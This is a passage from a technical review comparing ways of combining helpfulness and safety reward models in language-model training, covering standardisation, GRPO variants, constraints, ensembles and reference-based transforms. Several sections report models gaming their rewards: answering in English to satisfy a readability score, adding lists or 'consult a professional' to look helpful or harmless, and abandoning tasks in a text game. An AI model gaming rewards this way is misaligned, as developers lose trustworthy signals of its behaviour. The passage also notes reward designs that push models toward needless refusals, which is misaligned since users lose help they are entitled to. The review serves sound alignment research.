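This simple method treats all harms as equal, however severe. Dropping the pairs in which both responses are unsafe also discards any information about which is worse. And since a label can outweigh any difference in helpfulness, where annotators draw the line between safe and unsafe matters much more than it does with a graded cost. If they label a useful but slightly risky medical answer unsafe, the model learns to prefer even an empty refusal to it.

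The table shows how changes to the cost scores affect each kind of constraint, assuming the developer repeats any measurement after the scores change.

| Constraint | Same offset on every prompt | Offsets that differ between prompts | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on average cost, with or without high confidence | Moves the limit | Move the limit by their average | Matters unless the limit is 0 |
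| Improvement over the starting model | No effect | No effect | Matters unless b is 0 |
| Measured target for the average score | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Conformal cutoff | No effect | Can change which responses pass | No effect |
| Dominance over the starting model | No effect | Can change the result | No effect |
| Penalty on binary labels | No cost score to shift | No cost score to shift | No cost score to stretch |

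### Applying a limit while the model generates text

LARA, the method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, leaves the language model's weights alone. In its most successful form, it generates 20 responses to each prompt and returns the one with the highest value of

helpfulness − λ × cost.

LARA sets λ by searching for the value at which the average cost meets a limit, using 2,000 calibration prompts with 20 responses each. It repeats the calculation on 10,000 random resamples of the prompts and takes a value near the top of the resulting range. Choosing a high value protects against an unrepresentative sample of prompts but not against an error in the cost model's zero.

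LARA requires the average cost to stay at or below an absolute limit, so the limit depends on the cost model's zero and unit. The limit was −4 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.8 for a Qwen model of the same size. If 0 separated safe from unsafe, an average of 0.8 would be unsafe. The stated reason is that the Llama model already had a low average cost and the Qwen model needed a more permissive limit. In effect, both limits were set relative to the starting model, and writing them as required improvements over that model would have made this explicit.

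In tests of other limits on the Llama model, the useful range was narrow. With no weight on cost, the average cost was already −3.50, so Safe RLHF's limit of −3 would have changed nothing. A limit of −4 gave a λ of 0.6, a limit of −4.5 gave a λ of 17, and no λ could meet a limit of −5. A limit copied from another project could easily fall outside this range.

By the scores of Safe RLHF's publicly released reward and cost models, responses chosen with no weight on cost were highly harmful, and LARA's choice of λ gave a much better balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the two sets differed little. The LARA paper argues that GPT-4o-mini tends to merge helpfulness and harmlessness, because its ratings of them had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the released models' scores. That is plausible, but the released cost model comes from the same family of data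 as the one LARA used, so the two models may share errors. Human ratings would help settle whether the lower cost scores meant less harm. Both evaluations rated fully trained Safe RLHF above LARA and SafeDPO, even though Safe RLHF also relies on an absolute limit.

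## Does standardising the scores make them comparable?

Standardising a set of scores means subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. This removes the effect of a reward model's zero point and unit, so it looks like an easy way to put helpfulness and safety scores on one scale. Many developers already do this to some extent, because a widely used training algorithm standardises rewards.

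### Scoring responses against their group

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, has the language model write several responses to each prompt, often between 4 and 16. It scores them all and gives each response an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training then makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Earlier algorithms trained a second network to estimate the expected reward, but GRPO uses the group mean instead.

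Standardising the scores from a single reward model removes both the offset and the unit. With two models, the result depends on whether the rewards are standardised before or after they are added. Developers usually add them first and then standardise the total, as Liu, Dong and colleagues note in *GDPO* (2026). The offsets still cancel, but dividing the total by one number doesn't change the rewards' relative contributions, so the reward with the larger spread dominates.

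Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, calculate how strongly each reward is correlated with the advantage. If the rewards are uncorrelated with each other, this correlation is the reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. Suppose helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 5 and safety scores have a standard deviation of 1. The total then has a standard deviation of about 5.1, so the correlation is 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.20 for safety. Training would mostly follow helpfulness, however much the developer cares about safety.

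### Standardising each reward first

MO-GRPO and GDPO standardise each reward within the group before adding the rewards together, optionally with weights, rather than after. GDPO also standardises the totals over the whole batch of prompts, which keeps the advantages a similar size however many rewards there are.

Shifting either model's scores, or multiplying them by a positive constant, now has no effect, even if the shift or multiplier differs between prompts. In the three-response example, the harmful answer totals −0.25, the safe answer 0.63 and the refusal −0.37. The safe answer wins, and multiplying the safety scores by 4 or by 0.25 no longer changes the winner, as it did under a plain sum. Llama 2 whitens the scores only after merging them, which doesn't remove the effect of shifting or rescaling one model's scores.

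Ichihara and colleagues tested their method on translation into Japanese and Chinese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. They compared it with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GPT-4o-mini judged each trained model's translations against the original model's:

| Language and model | GRPO wins | Dr. GRPO wins | MO-GRPO wins |
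|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, Sarashina | 66.0% | 68.4% | 76.8% |
| Japanese, Qwen | 53.0% | 69.6% | 88.8% |
| Japanese, Llama | 35.6% | 42.6% | 68.8% |
| Chinese, Qwen | 53.9% | 62.4% | 68.1% |
| Chinese, Llama | 33.2% | 28.3% | 71.7% |

The readability score for Japanese penalised difficult words, and the Llama model trained with GRPO learned to avoid them by answering in English. Its readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In the Chinese test, 68.7% of the GRPO-trained model's outputs weren't in Chinese, compared with 14.7% for the original model and 5.6% for the one trained with MO-GRPO.

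Much of that gap came from a loophole in one reward. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for answering in a language other than Chinese, GRPO's share of non-Chinese outputs dropped to 1.2% and its win rate rose to 71.5%, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0%.

GDPO, from Nvidia, starts from a different complaint, that adding rewards first throws information away. Suppose a group has two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards. If one response fails both tests and the other passes one, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If the other response passes both tests, the advantages are the same. Standardising each reward first raises them to −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case. Some of the results were:

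| Task and model | Measure | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software tools, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Accuracy | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | Correct format | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| Competition maths (AIME), DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | Accuracy | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Responses over the length limit | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| Programming (CodeContests), DeepSeek-R1 7B | Tests passed | 63.2% | 65.8% |
| | Responses over the length limit | 14.2% | 14.3% |

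Before training, the maths model scored 29.8% and went over the length limit 91.5% of the time, so GDPO shortened its answers with almost no loss of accuracy.

*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument about lost information to continuous rewards for image captions. It proves that when rewards are added first, two responses with the same total always get the same advantage, however different their individual rewards. But a weighted sum is supposed to do this, because if the weights express what the developer wants, responses with equal totals are equally good. Standardising the rewards before adding them replaces the developer's weights with ones that depend on the spread of each reward.

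A later comparison, *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026), found a smaller advantage for GDPO. They trained programming models of four sizes with seven rewards. Average scores for GRPO and GDPO were within 0.2 points at three sizes, and GDPO was 1.6 points ahead at the largest. Their own method did best at every size. It keeps the weighted total of the raw rewards and changes only the number that divides it, so the developer's relative weights keep their meaning. This makes sense for rewards with known ranges, such as the share of tests passed, but it wouldn't help with two reward models whose units are unknown.

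The MO-GRPO and GDPO experiments show that standardising can keep one reward from dominating another. But none of them combined separately trained helpfulness and safety models, so they don't show that the resulting balance is right for safety.

### A trivial difference can cancel a large one

Suppose a user asks a harmless question and the language model writes three responses:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Standardised helpfulness | Standardised safety | Total |
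|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2.01 | −1.22 | 1.22 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 1.99 | 1.22 | −1.22 | 0 |

All three totals are 0, so the language model learns nothing from this prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the helpfulness scores predict that 88% of people would find C more helpful than A, but the safety scores predict that only 50.5% would find A safer than C. Standardising makes these two score differences equal and opposite. GDPO's second standardisation doesn't help, because it leaves a total of 0 at 0.

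With equal weights, standardising makes one unit of safety worth as many units of helpfulness as the helpfulness standard deviation divided by the safety standard deviation. That ratio is 100 on this prompt and 0.95 in the three-response example about a dangerous question. A unit of safety therefore counts for far more on the prompt where the choice of response hardly affects safety.

If these tiny differences are random, they will favour different kinds of response on different prompts and partly cancel over many prompts, but they will still make training noisier. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, all else equal, the minimum error in GRPO's updates is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward. A small but consistent tendency is worse because it doesn't cancel. If a safety model slightly prefers answers with warnings, standardising would turn that preference into a full-strength reward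 on every harmless prompt.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) describes a case in which this kind of amplification ruined training. Language models played a text game about household tasks, with a reward of 10 for completing a task and a much smaller reward for improving their predictions of what they would see next. When every attempt in a group failed, the small reward supplied most of the variation, and dividing by the standard deviation scaled that variation up to the same size as in any other group. The models learned to make their surroundings predictable and stopped completing tasks. Weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 on the small reward all ended with success rates of 0% or 1%, because the standardisation cancelled the weight. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored performance to the level of models trained without the small reward.

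Wang added the rewards together before standardising them, so standardising magnified tiny differences mainly when the main reward didn't vary. Standardising each reward separately magnifies tiny differences in a safety model's scores on every prompt, even if the helpfulness scores vary a lot.

MO-GRPO's third experiment may show the cancellation in practice. It combined a reward model that tends to prefer longer answers with a reward for matching a reference length. Training a Llama model with GRPO raised its reward model score from 5.26 to 5.56 and lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.37. Training with MO-GRPO left the scores almost unchanged, at 5.28 and 0.42. Ichihara and colleagues regard this as the best outcome when two important rewards conflict, but that depends on how much each reward matters, which the method doesn't take into account.

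### Using a spread from many prompts

Dividing by each group's own standard deviation unnecessarily discards how large the score gaps on one prompt are relative to those on another, which pairwise comparisons do constrain. If the reward model is accurate, a helpfulness gap of 2 on any prompt means stronger agreement about which response is more helpful than a gap of 0.02 on any other.

A developer can instead subtract the group mean and divide by a standard deviation measured over many prompts. If that standard deviation is 2 for both models, the totals for A, B and C become −0.495, 0 and 0.495, and training favours the most helpful response. The offsets still cancel, and so does a change in either model's unit.

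Ichihara and colleagues tried something close to this, using a mean and a standard deviation estimated once from older translation data. Neither reward was exploited, and the results were only slightly worse than with MO-GRPO. They concluded that a reasonable scale matters more than standardising within each group. However, the standard deviation has to be estimated from suitable data, and it differed between sets of translations.

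Adding a constant to each standard deviation before dividing also keeps tiny differences from being inflated. With 0.1 added, response A's standardised safety score falls from 1.22 to 0.09. But 0.1 is measured in the safety model's units, so the developer again has to know what one unit means.

### Equal spread is not equal importance

Even a good estimate of the spread doesn't determine how much a gain on one score should count against a loss on another. The spread depends on the reward model's unit and on which responses the language model writes. If most responses are safe, safety scores may vary little, even though the rare harmful response matters a great deal.

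Ichihara and colleagues list equal weighting as a limitation of their method when priorities differ, as with safety and style. A developer can give safety a larger weight, but that weight applies to one standard deviation of the safety score, the size of which changes from group to group.

Suppose annotators label responses safe or unsafe, and scores are standardised within groups of 16 responses. If 8 are unsafe, standardising puts safe and unsafe responses 2.0 apart. If only 1 is unsafe, they are 4.1 apart. The penalty for an unsafe response therefore roughly doubles as the language model becomes safer, even if the developer changes nothing. A larger penalty for rare harms might be a good idea, but the formula for the standard deviation determines its size, not the developer. If all 16 responses are unsafe, they all get 0, just as they would if all were safe.

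Rewards also stop improving at different times. *SAW* (2026) plots a run in which the reward for correct answers levelled off quickly while the reward for correct format kept changing. Its method adjusts the rewards' weights during training.

The weights are even less meaningful when rewards are correlated. If a safety model and a politeness model both reward apologies, adding their standardised scores counts apologies twice. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (2026) removes the correlations before adding the scores, using a running estimate of the correlations because they shift as the language model changes. In *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026), however, removing the correlation between two nearly identical rewards caused training to lower the reward with the smaller weight. With three or four correlated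 rewards, the method reached higher rewards in training than GDPO but was no more accurate on new tasks.

Liu and colleagues found that weighting rewards often fails to prioritise them as intended, even when the rewards are simple checks. They gave a maths model one reward for correct answers and another for staying under a length limit. The length reward was much easier to earn. Reducing its weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed how often AIME answers exceeded the limit by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only reducing it to 0.25 had a clear effect.

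A gate that gave the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With GDPO, it raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of answers over the length limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. Changing the weight then had more predictable effects. The gate checks the raw correctness reward, where 1 means correct, so it relies on a fixed point that standardising removes.

### A standardised score can't show that a response is safe enough

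Suppose the safety scores for one group of responses are −3, −2 and −1, and those for another are 5, 6 and 7. Standardising within each group turns both sets into −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If zero had a meaning in the original scores, that meaning is lost. A threshold of 0 would then reject the least safe response in each group and pass the other two, whether the responses are all safe or all dangerous.

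A limit on average cost also fails, because each group's standardised scores average 0 by construction. A limit of 0 is therefore always met exactly, and the Lagrange multiplier never changes.

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen et al., 2026) avoids this by keeping two versions of each cost. The raw cost is 1 if a response breaks a rule and 0 if it doesn't, so its average is the rate of violations. The developer sets a limit on that rate, such as 1%, and uses the measured rate to adjust the multiplier. The developer uses the standardised cost only to update the model.

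Girgis and colleagues standardise each cost before combining it with the reward. If they standardised the total instead, its standard deviation would depend on all the multipliers, so raising one would change the strength of every other term. In tests on a grid game, simulated driving and mathematics, their method kept costs within the limits better than standardising the total did. They acknowledge that it doesn't exactly optimise the original constrained objective, because each multiplier now applies to a standardised cost.

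### Several models for the same goal

Standardising is easier to defend when several reward models measure the same thing. Developers use such ensembles because a language model in training exploits the errors of any one reward model, and the other members may not share those errors. If two members score the same responses for helpfulness and one's scores have twice the spread, the most likely reason is that they use different units. Because both measure helpfulness, developers don't also have to decide how much of one quality is worth a given amount of another.

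*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested three ways of combining the scores of five reward models: the average, the minimum, and the average minus a multiple of the variance between the models' scores. The researchers used a larger reward model in place of people to label the training data and evaluate the results. In some tests, they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement.

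When the ensemble picked the best of up to 12,500 responses, quality was as much as 75% higher than with a single reward model trained on the same noisy labels. Selecting by the average score eventually made responses worse, but selecting by either of the two cautious rules did not. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules prevented this decline with a KL penalty weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably hurt performance.

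Averaging requires the scores to have a common unit, and the other two rules also require a common zero. Coste and colleagues trained their ensemble members on the same data with the same settings, varying only the random seed, so the members' scores may have been at similar levels. The fact that taking the minimum worked there is therefore weak evidence that it would work for models trained separately on different data.

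Eisenstein and colleagues added a penalty to align the zeros of their reward models. They also varied the random seed used in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a network learns from general text. The reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar data, but when two models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 responses, they gave their highest scores to different responses more than half the time. Ensembles of models with different pretraining seeds worked better than ensembles whose members shared their pretraining.

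Putting scores on a common scale doesn't remove errors that all the ensemble's members share. In the same experiments, summaries became too short when the ensemble rewarded factual accuracy and too long when it rewarded general quality. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that adding more members with the same bias to an ensemble leads to the model that is best according to the biased average.

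### Penalising disagreement

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, choose among finished responses and avoid those that people are likely to disagree about. For a set of scores R for one response, they calculate

V = −(1/β) × log(average of e^(−β × R)),

where a larger β gives low scores more influence. (This β is separate from the weight on the KL penalty.) The average score minus V is the risk premium, which is 0 when all the scores agree. A developer can pick the response with the highest V, and can also cap the premium or penalise it further. On prompts where people disagreed most, this raised the average human rating and reduced the spread.

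Zou and colleagues point out that adding a constant to every score leaves the premium unchanged, which suits reward models whose zero point is arbitrary. With β at 1, scores of 1 and 3 have a premium of 0.43, and so do scores of 101 and 103. But the premium depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling the scores to 2 and 6 raises it to 1.33, so a cap chosen for one reward model may be far too strict for another.

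The constant also has to be the same for all the scores. If the scores 1 and 3 come from two reward models, raising the second model's offset by 5 changes them to 1 and 8. The premium then rises to 2.81, although neither model's preferences have changed. Zou and colleagues' main method avoids this problem by estimating disagreement from small perturbations of a single reward model's scoring.

### Why ranks don't solve the problem

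Ranks don't depend on the zero or the unit, so a developer might replace each model's scores with ranks and add those. On the harmless prompt, A, B and C would get 1, 2 and 3 points for helpfulness and 3, 2 and 1 for safety, so they would tie again. But ranking discards the size of the gaps between scores, so adjacent scores end up one step apart whether they differ by 0.01 or by 1.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, argue that a rank transform does not by itself justify adding scores from different judges. Adding assumes that a one-step rise from one judge offsets a one-step drop from another, and a ranking provides no evidence of that. If the gaps between a judge's scores aren't meaningful, they write, the developer must fit the scores to a target shared by all the judges, for example by isotonic calibration. The same objection applies to adding quantiles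 that rank a response's scores against those of samples from the starting model.

Afrin and Shihab standardise each judge's scores over a separate calibration set. They note that this leaves offsets that differ between prompts, and that these offsets inflate the measured disagreement between judges.

Low disagreement can be misleading as well. If J judges have equally large errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

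σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J).

If five judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average score still has 60% of a single judge's error variance, compared with 20% if the errors were independent. Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal a shared error, because a response that all the judges overrate can get the same scores as one that is really better. In one of their audits, four learned judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

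They also compared ways of combining five judges' scores to pick one of a language model's 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems. The average picked a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, the minimum for 10.8%, and the best single judge for 7.5%. No rule was reliably better or worse than the plain average at finding correct answers. Only 3% of the language model's answers were correct, so the test could easily have missed a modest difference.

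## What is gained by scoring each response against a reference response?

Standardising sets the zero at the mean score of whichever responses are in the group. A developer can instead choose the zero by picking a reference response for each prompt and subtracting its score from every other response's score. This cancels any constant that a reward model adds to all of a prompt's scores. Such constants already cancel in a plain sum under a KL penalty, but subtracting the reference score also lets the developer transform the scores nonlinearly, for example by flattening high ones, without the result depending on an arbitrary zero.

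Wang and colleagues do this with what they call the log-sigmoid-centred transformation:

new reward = log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, reference)).

### The log-probability of beating the reference

The formula comes from asking what alignment should achieve. Suppose every response is either good or not, and the developer wants the responses that the starting model would give if it gave only good ones. By Bayes' rule, each response should then have a probability proportional to

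(starting probability) × P(good).

Raising P(good) to the power 1/β lets the developer control how strongly training favours good responses. If the reward is log P(good), the result matches the ideal trained model under a KL penalty, which weights the starting model's probability of each response by e^(reward / β).

Wang and colleagues call a response good if a person would prefer it to the reference. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of this as σ(r(x, y) − r(x, reference)), and the transformation is the logarithm of that probability. A reward model trained on good-or-bad labels for single responses would need no reference.

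The slope of the curve at any point equals the probability that the response loses to the reference. Reward rises at a rate of 0.95 per unit of score for a response 3 units below the reference, 0.5 for one level with it, and 0.05 for one 3 units above it. If one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time, the transformation cuts the second response's boost relative to the first from a factor of about 10 to 1.01.

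### Adding the rewards comes to mean "and"

With two reward models, the developer picks a reference for each and adds the transformed scores:

total = log σ(helpfulness − its reference) + log σ(safety − its reference).

Adding logarithms multiplies the probabilities. If the two judgments are independent, the total is the log-probability that a response is good on both counts.

The transformed sum separates the two responses that the plain sum treated alike. The balanced response beats its references 90% of the time on each quality, while the lopsided one beats them 45% of the time on one quality and 99% on the other. The chance of being good on both qualities is 0.81 for the balanced response and 0.45 for the lopsided one. With β at 1, training on the transformed sum favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8.

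Wang and colleagues assume independence only for a fixed prompt and response, so only the person judging varies. The assumption fails when one belief affects both judgments. Suppose an answer recommends a home remedy that half of annotators believe in. Believers find it more helpful and less harmful than the references, and everyone else finds it worse on both counts. The probability that an annotator considers the answer good is 50% on each count, so the product is 25%, but half of annotators consider it good on both. Suppose instead that an answer explains how to pick a lock, and half of annotators think the method would work. They find the answer helpful but harmful, while the others find it useless but harmless. The product is still 25%, but no annotator considers the answer good on both counts.

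We can't tell which case applies from two reward models trained on separate comparisons. This hardly matters for the balanced and lopsided responses, because however the judgments depend on each other, the chance of being good on both counts must be between 80% and 90% for the balanced response and between 44% and 45% for the lopsided one. Dependence matters much more for responses near 50% on both qualities, and typical responses fall there if the references are themselves typical.

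### The reference takes over from the weight

Wang and colleagues add the transformed scores without weights because they see no clear meaning for a weight. Lowering the reference score for one quality has a similar effect to lowering that quality's weight, because more responses then score well above the reference, where the curve flattens, and training concentrates on the other quality.

The three-response example shows how much this choice matters. The harmful answer scores 4 on helpfulness and −3 on safety, the safe partial answer scores 2 and 1, and the refusal scores −1 and 2. The table gives each response's chance of beating both references, assuming the two outcomes are independent.

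| Helpfulness reference | Safety reference | Harmful answer | Safe partial answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −3 | 25.0% | 11.7% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.3% | 3.2% | 0.3% |
| −2 | 2 | 0.7% | 26.4% | 36.6% |

A different response wins under each pair of references. In the top row, both references match the harmful answer, as they might if the starting model usually complied with such requests. In the middle row, the safety reference matches the refusal instead. The bottom row also lowers the helpfulness reference so far that even a refusal usually scores above it.

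For harmlessness on its own, Wang and colleagues used variations on "I can't answer that" as the reference. A stock refusal is a poor standard for helpfulness, so for helpfulness they used the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on the same prompt. To estimate it, they sampled 64 responses to each prompt, trained two small predictors for the mean and standard deviation of the scores, and assumed that scores follow a bell curve. They advise choosing a reference that is good, that the language model can reach, and that lies where the reward model is reliable.

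A stock refusal is acceptable on almost any dangerous prompt, so it ties the safety score to something outside the model. A percentile, by contrast, depends on the starting model. If 95% of that model's responses to a prompt are dangerous, the response at the 85th percentile is dangerous too. A constraint relative to the starting model has the same weakness. More generally, *ResponseRank* (2025) defines an item's value as its measured advantage over a reference item plus the reference's own value, which the comparison does not measure.

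A stock refusal is also a hard reference to beat on safety. The safe partial answer beats it only 27% of the time, so the language model always earns a substantial reward for becoming more like a refusal. The developer then depends on the helpfulness term to keep the model from refusing too often.

### The unit still matters

σ gives the right probability only if score gaps are log-odds, so the result still depends on the scale of the scores, as it did with a plain weighted sum. With the references in the middle row, multiplying every safety score by 4, including the reference's, makes the refusal win, while multiplying them by 0.25 makes the harmful answer win.

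Developers can check the scale of a reward model's scores with ordinary comparisons. When two responses' scores differ by 2, people should prefer the higher-scoring one 88% of the time. If they prefer it only 75% of the time, the scores are too spread out and the developer can shrink them. But even on a correct scale, the gap measures how consistently people prefer one response to the other, not how much the difference matters.

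The transformation avoids the worst fault of standardising within a group. On the harmless prompt where standardising made responses A, B and C tie, using B as the reference for both qualities gives totals of −2.00, −1.39 and −1.01. The most helpful response, C, scores highest, and the tiny safety differences are not magnified.

### The experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness

Wang and colleagues trained separate reward models on Anthropic's public comparisons, 44,000 for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. They used half of each set for the reward models and the other half for training the language model. The reward models had 220 million parameters (T5-base), and the language model was PaLM 2-XXS, the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 in the study.

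When the language model was trained on one reward at a time, the transformed reward produced better responses than the raw one at every distance from the starting model. This held whether the responses were judged by a larger reward model (T5-XXL) trained on the same comparisons or by a prompted PaLM 2 model. Training on raw scores also taught the language model shortcuts, such as formatting answers as lists to seem helpful or telling users to consult a professional to seem harmless. Both were much less common with the transformed reward.

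Wang and colleagues compared the transformed sum with a weighted sum of raw scores. They tried nine weights on helpfulness, from 0.1 to 0.9, and reported the best. They counted a response as a win if the larger reward model scored it above the starting model's median on both qualities. They ran the comparison with both reinforcement learning and best-of-k sampling, which generates up to 191 responses and keeps the one with the highest combined reward.

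The transformed sum won more often in both settings. Wang and colleagues attribute its gains under best-of-k sampling and light training to the "and" effect, because neither allows much exploitation of the reward models. The transformed sum also more often chose responses whose two scores were close together. With heavier training, the weighted sum's results got worse while the transformed sum kept a large lead. Under the weighted sum, the language model pushed its harmlessness scores very high even though harmlessness had the smaller weight, and it exploited the helpfulness model harder to compensate.

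These results may favor the transformed sum, because the measure of success, beating the median on both qualities, is close to what it rewards, whereas a weighted sum rewards something else. The judge was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models and may share their errors. Reinforcement learning used only prompts from the helpfulness data, which contain fewer of the dangerous requests where the two goals conflict most.

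In the combined tests, Wang and colleagues also used references other than stock refusals, and chose them based on which weights worked best in a weighted sum. For best-of-k sampling, equal weights worked best, so they used the starting model's median on each quality. For reinforcement learning, a helpfulness weight of 0.6 worked best, so they raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile. They say that better choices may exist.

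### Why neither half works alone

Wang and colleagues also tested the two halves of the transformation separately on helpfulness. Subtracting the reference without applying the log-sigmoid performed the same as the raw reward, and applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting a reference performed worse.

Subtracting a reference response's score shifts every score for that prompt by the same amount, and this offset cancels in training with a KL penalty. The subtraction can still make the updates less noisy, which may be why *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* (2024) builds a method on it. The method samples several baseline responses to each prompt from the starting model and uses their scores as a penalty, without applying a nonlinear transformation.

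Without a reference response, the log-sigmoid uses a raw score of 0 as the reference point for every prompt. How much it shrinks the gap between two responses then depends on the prompt's offset, a constant that is added to all of that prompt's scores and is unrelated to response quality. If two responses score 1 and −1, their transformed scores differ by 1.0. If the offset were 5 higher, the raw scores would be 6 and 4 and the transformed gap would be only 0.016, so the prompt would contribute almost nothing to training. If the offset were 5 lower, the gap would be 1.98, almost the same as without the transformation.

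### Using the probability itself

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the logarithm. Its method, Preference as Reward (PAR), sets the reward to the probability that a response beats one from the starting model, averaged over ten such reference responses by default. One reference response worked about as well as ten. Using the sigmoid without any reference did much worse, which fits the results of Wang and colleagues. PAR applies the sigmoid to the difference between the response's score and the reference's score, so adding a constant to both scores doesn't change the reward, but rescaling them does.

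Without the logarithm, the reward is nearly flat at the bottom as well as the top. Raising a response's chance of beating the reference from 1% to 5% adds 0.04 to the reward, but would add 1.6 with the logarithm. Adding the probabilities from two models also doesn't require a response to do well on both. A response that beats its references 5% of the time on safety and 99% on helpfulness totals 1.04, more than the 1.00 of a response at 50% on each. Fu and colleagues designed and tested PAR for a single reward model, so this isn't a fault in their work, but a developer combining models would want to restore the logarithm.

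Their tests were less kind to the log-sigmoid-centred method. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and had DeepSeek-V3 compare its responses with the starting model's, with a correction for length:

| Reward | Wins against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Standardised with a running mean and standard deviation | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid-centred, 85th percentile | 47.6% |
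| Rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

The log-sigmoid-centred reward prevented a collapse, but left the model slightly worse than before training. This may be because it limits high rewards but not low ones. Fu and colleagues argue that large rewards of either sign make it harder for the training algorithm to estimate the expected reward. The comparison also used a single KL penalty and a fixed length of training, while Wang and colleagues compared methods across a range of penalties.

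Rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1 came second, although it is linear and uses no reference response. It divides all the scores by their running range, which has much the same effect as raising the KL penalty. A good part of PAR's advantage over the raw score may therefore come simply from smaller rewards. But when Fu and colleagues doubled the length of training, the rescaled reward's win rate fell while PAR's held up. They say that PAR does little to improve the best checkpoint and mainly makes it easier to stop at a good one.

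The reward model's predicted preferences matched DeepSeek-V3's verdicts fairly well up to about 0.8, but less closely above that. This supports flattening the reward for high scores. It is also a reason not to treat a predicted preference of 99% as a real 99% chance that the response would be preferred.

### Ranking against many references

A developer who samples enough responses from the starting model can also remove the scores' dependence on the reward model's unit. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) replaces each score with its quantile, the share of the starting model's responses to the same prompt that score lower. Any change that preserves the order of the scores, such as shifting or stretching them, leaves the quantile unchanged, even if the change differs between prompts.

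Balashankar and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each prompt. By their error bound, the estimated quantiles are then all within 14 percentage points of the true ones with 95% confidence. They apply the bend to the quantile, so it falls at the same place in the starting model's range on every prompt. This let them choose its shape on simple simulated models. To protect against an attacker who tries four times and keeps the most harmful response, they used a curve that is steep at the bottom:

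reward = −e^(−10 × quantile).

This raised the win rate against such attacks by up to 5% over the best alternative, as measured by a larger reward model's scores. Other curves raised best-of-4 win rates by up to 3% for helpfulness and 8% for summaries.

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) uses the same quantile for a different purpose. Its method, QRPO, trains on single scored responses instead of pairs, which requires the constant that makes the ideal model's probabilities sum to 1. That constant is normally impractical to compute, but the starting model's quantiles are spread evenly from 0 to 1 on every prompt, so it always equals β × (e^(1/β) − 1). At the start of training, QRPO makes a response more likely only if its quantile is above a threshold that depends on β alone, so a given β means the same thing whatever the reward model's unit. The threshold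 is 0.77 when β is 0.1 and 0.95 when β is 0.01.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with QRPO on one chat dataset had a length-corrected win rate of 50.6% on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, compared with 47.7% with DPO. On programming problems, QRPO training raised the share of tests passed from 20.9% to 32.7%, while DPO training raised it to 30.2%. The chat result used only one reference response per prompt, so each "quantile" was either 0 or 1.

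Neither paper combined separate helpfulness and safety models. Adding quantiles from such models would have the same drawback as adding ranks. Quantiles also have a maximum, and Matrenok and colleagues note that quantiles become less informative once the language model has improved far beyond the starting model. They suggest replacing the reference model from time to time.

### A threshold on the raw score

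Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, take their curve from economics, where an extra unit of a good is usually worth less to someone who already has plenty. They transform the harmlessness score r and add the raw helpfulness score. With their best settings, the transformed score is

log(r − τ + 1) if r is above τ, and 2 × (r − τ) otherwise,

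where τ is the threshold for a satisfactory response. The shape resembles the log-sigmoid, steep below the threshold and flatter above it. But τ is a fixed raw score, the same for every prompt, so an offset on one prompt moves its responses along the curve. With τ at 0, a response that scores −2 earns −4. If the prompt's offset were 5 higher, the same response would score 3 and earn 1.4.

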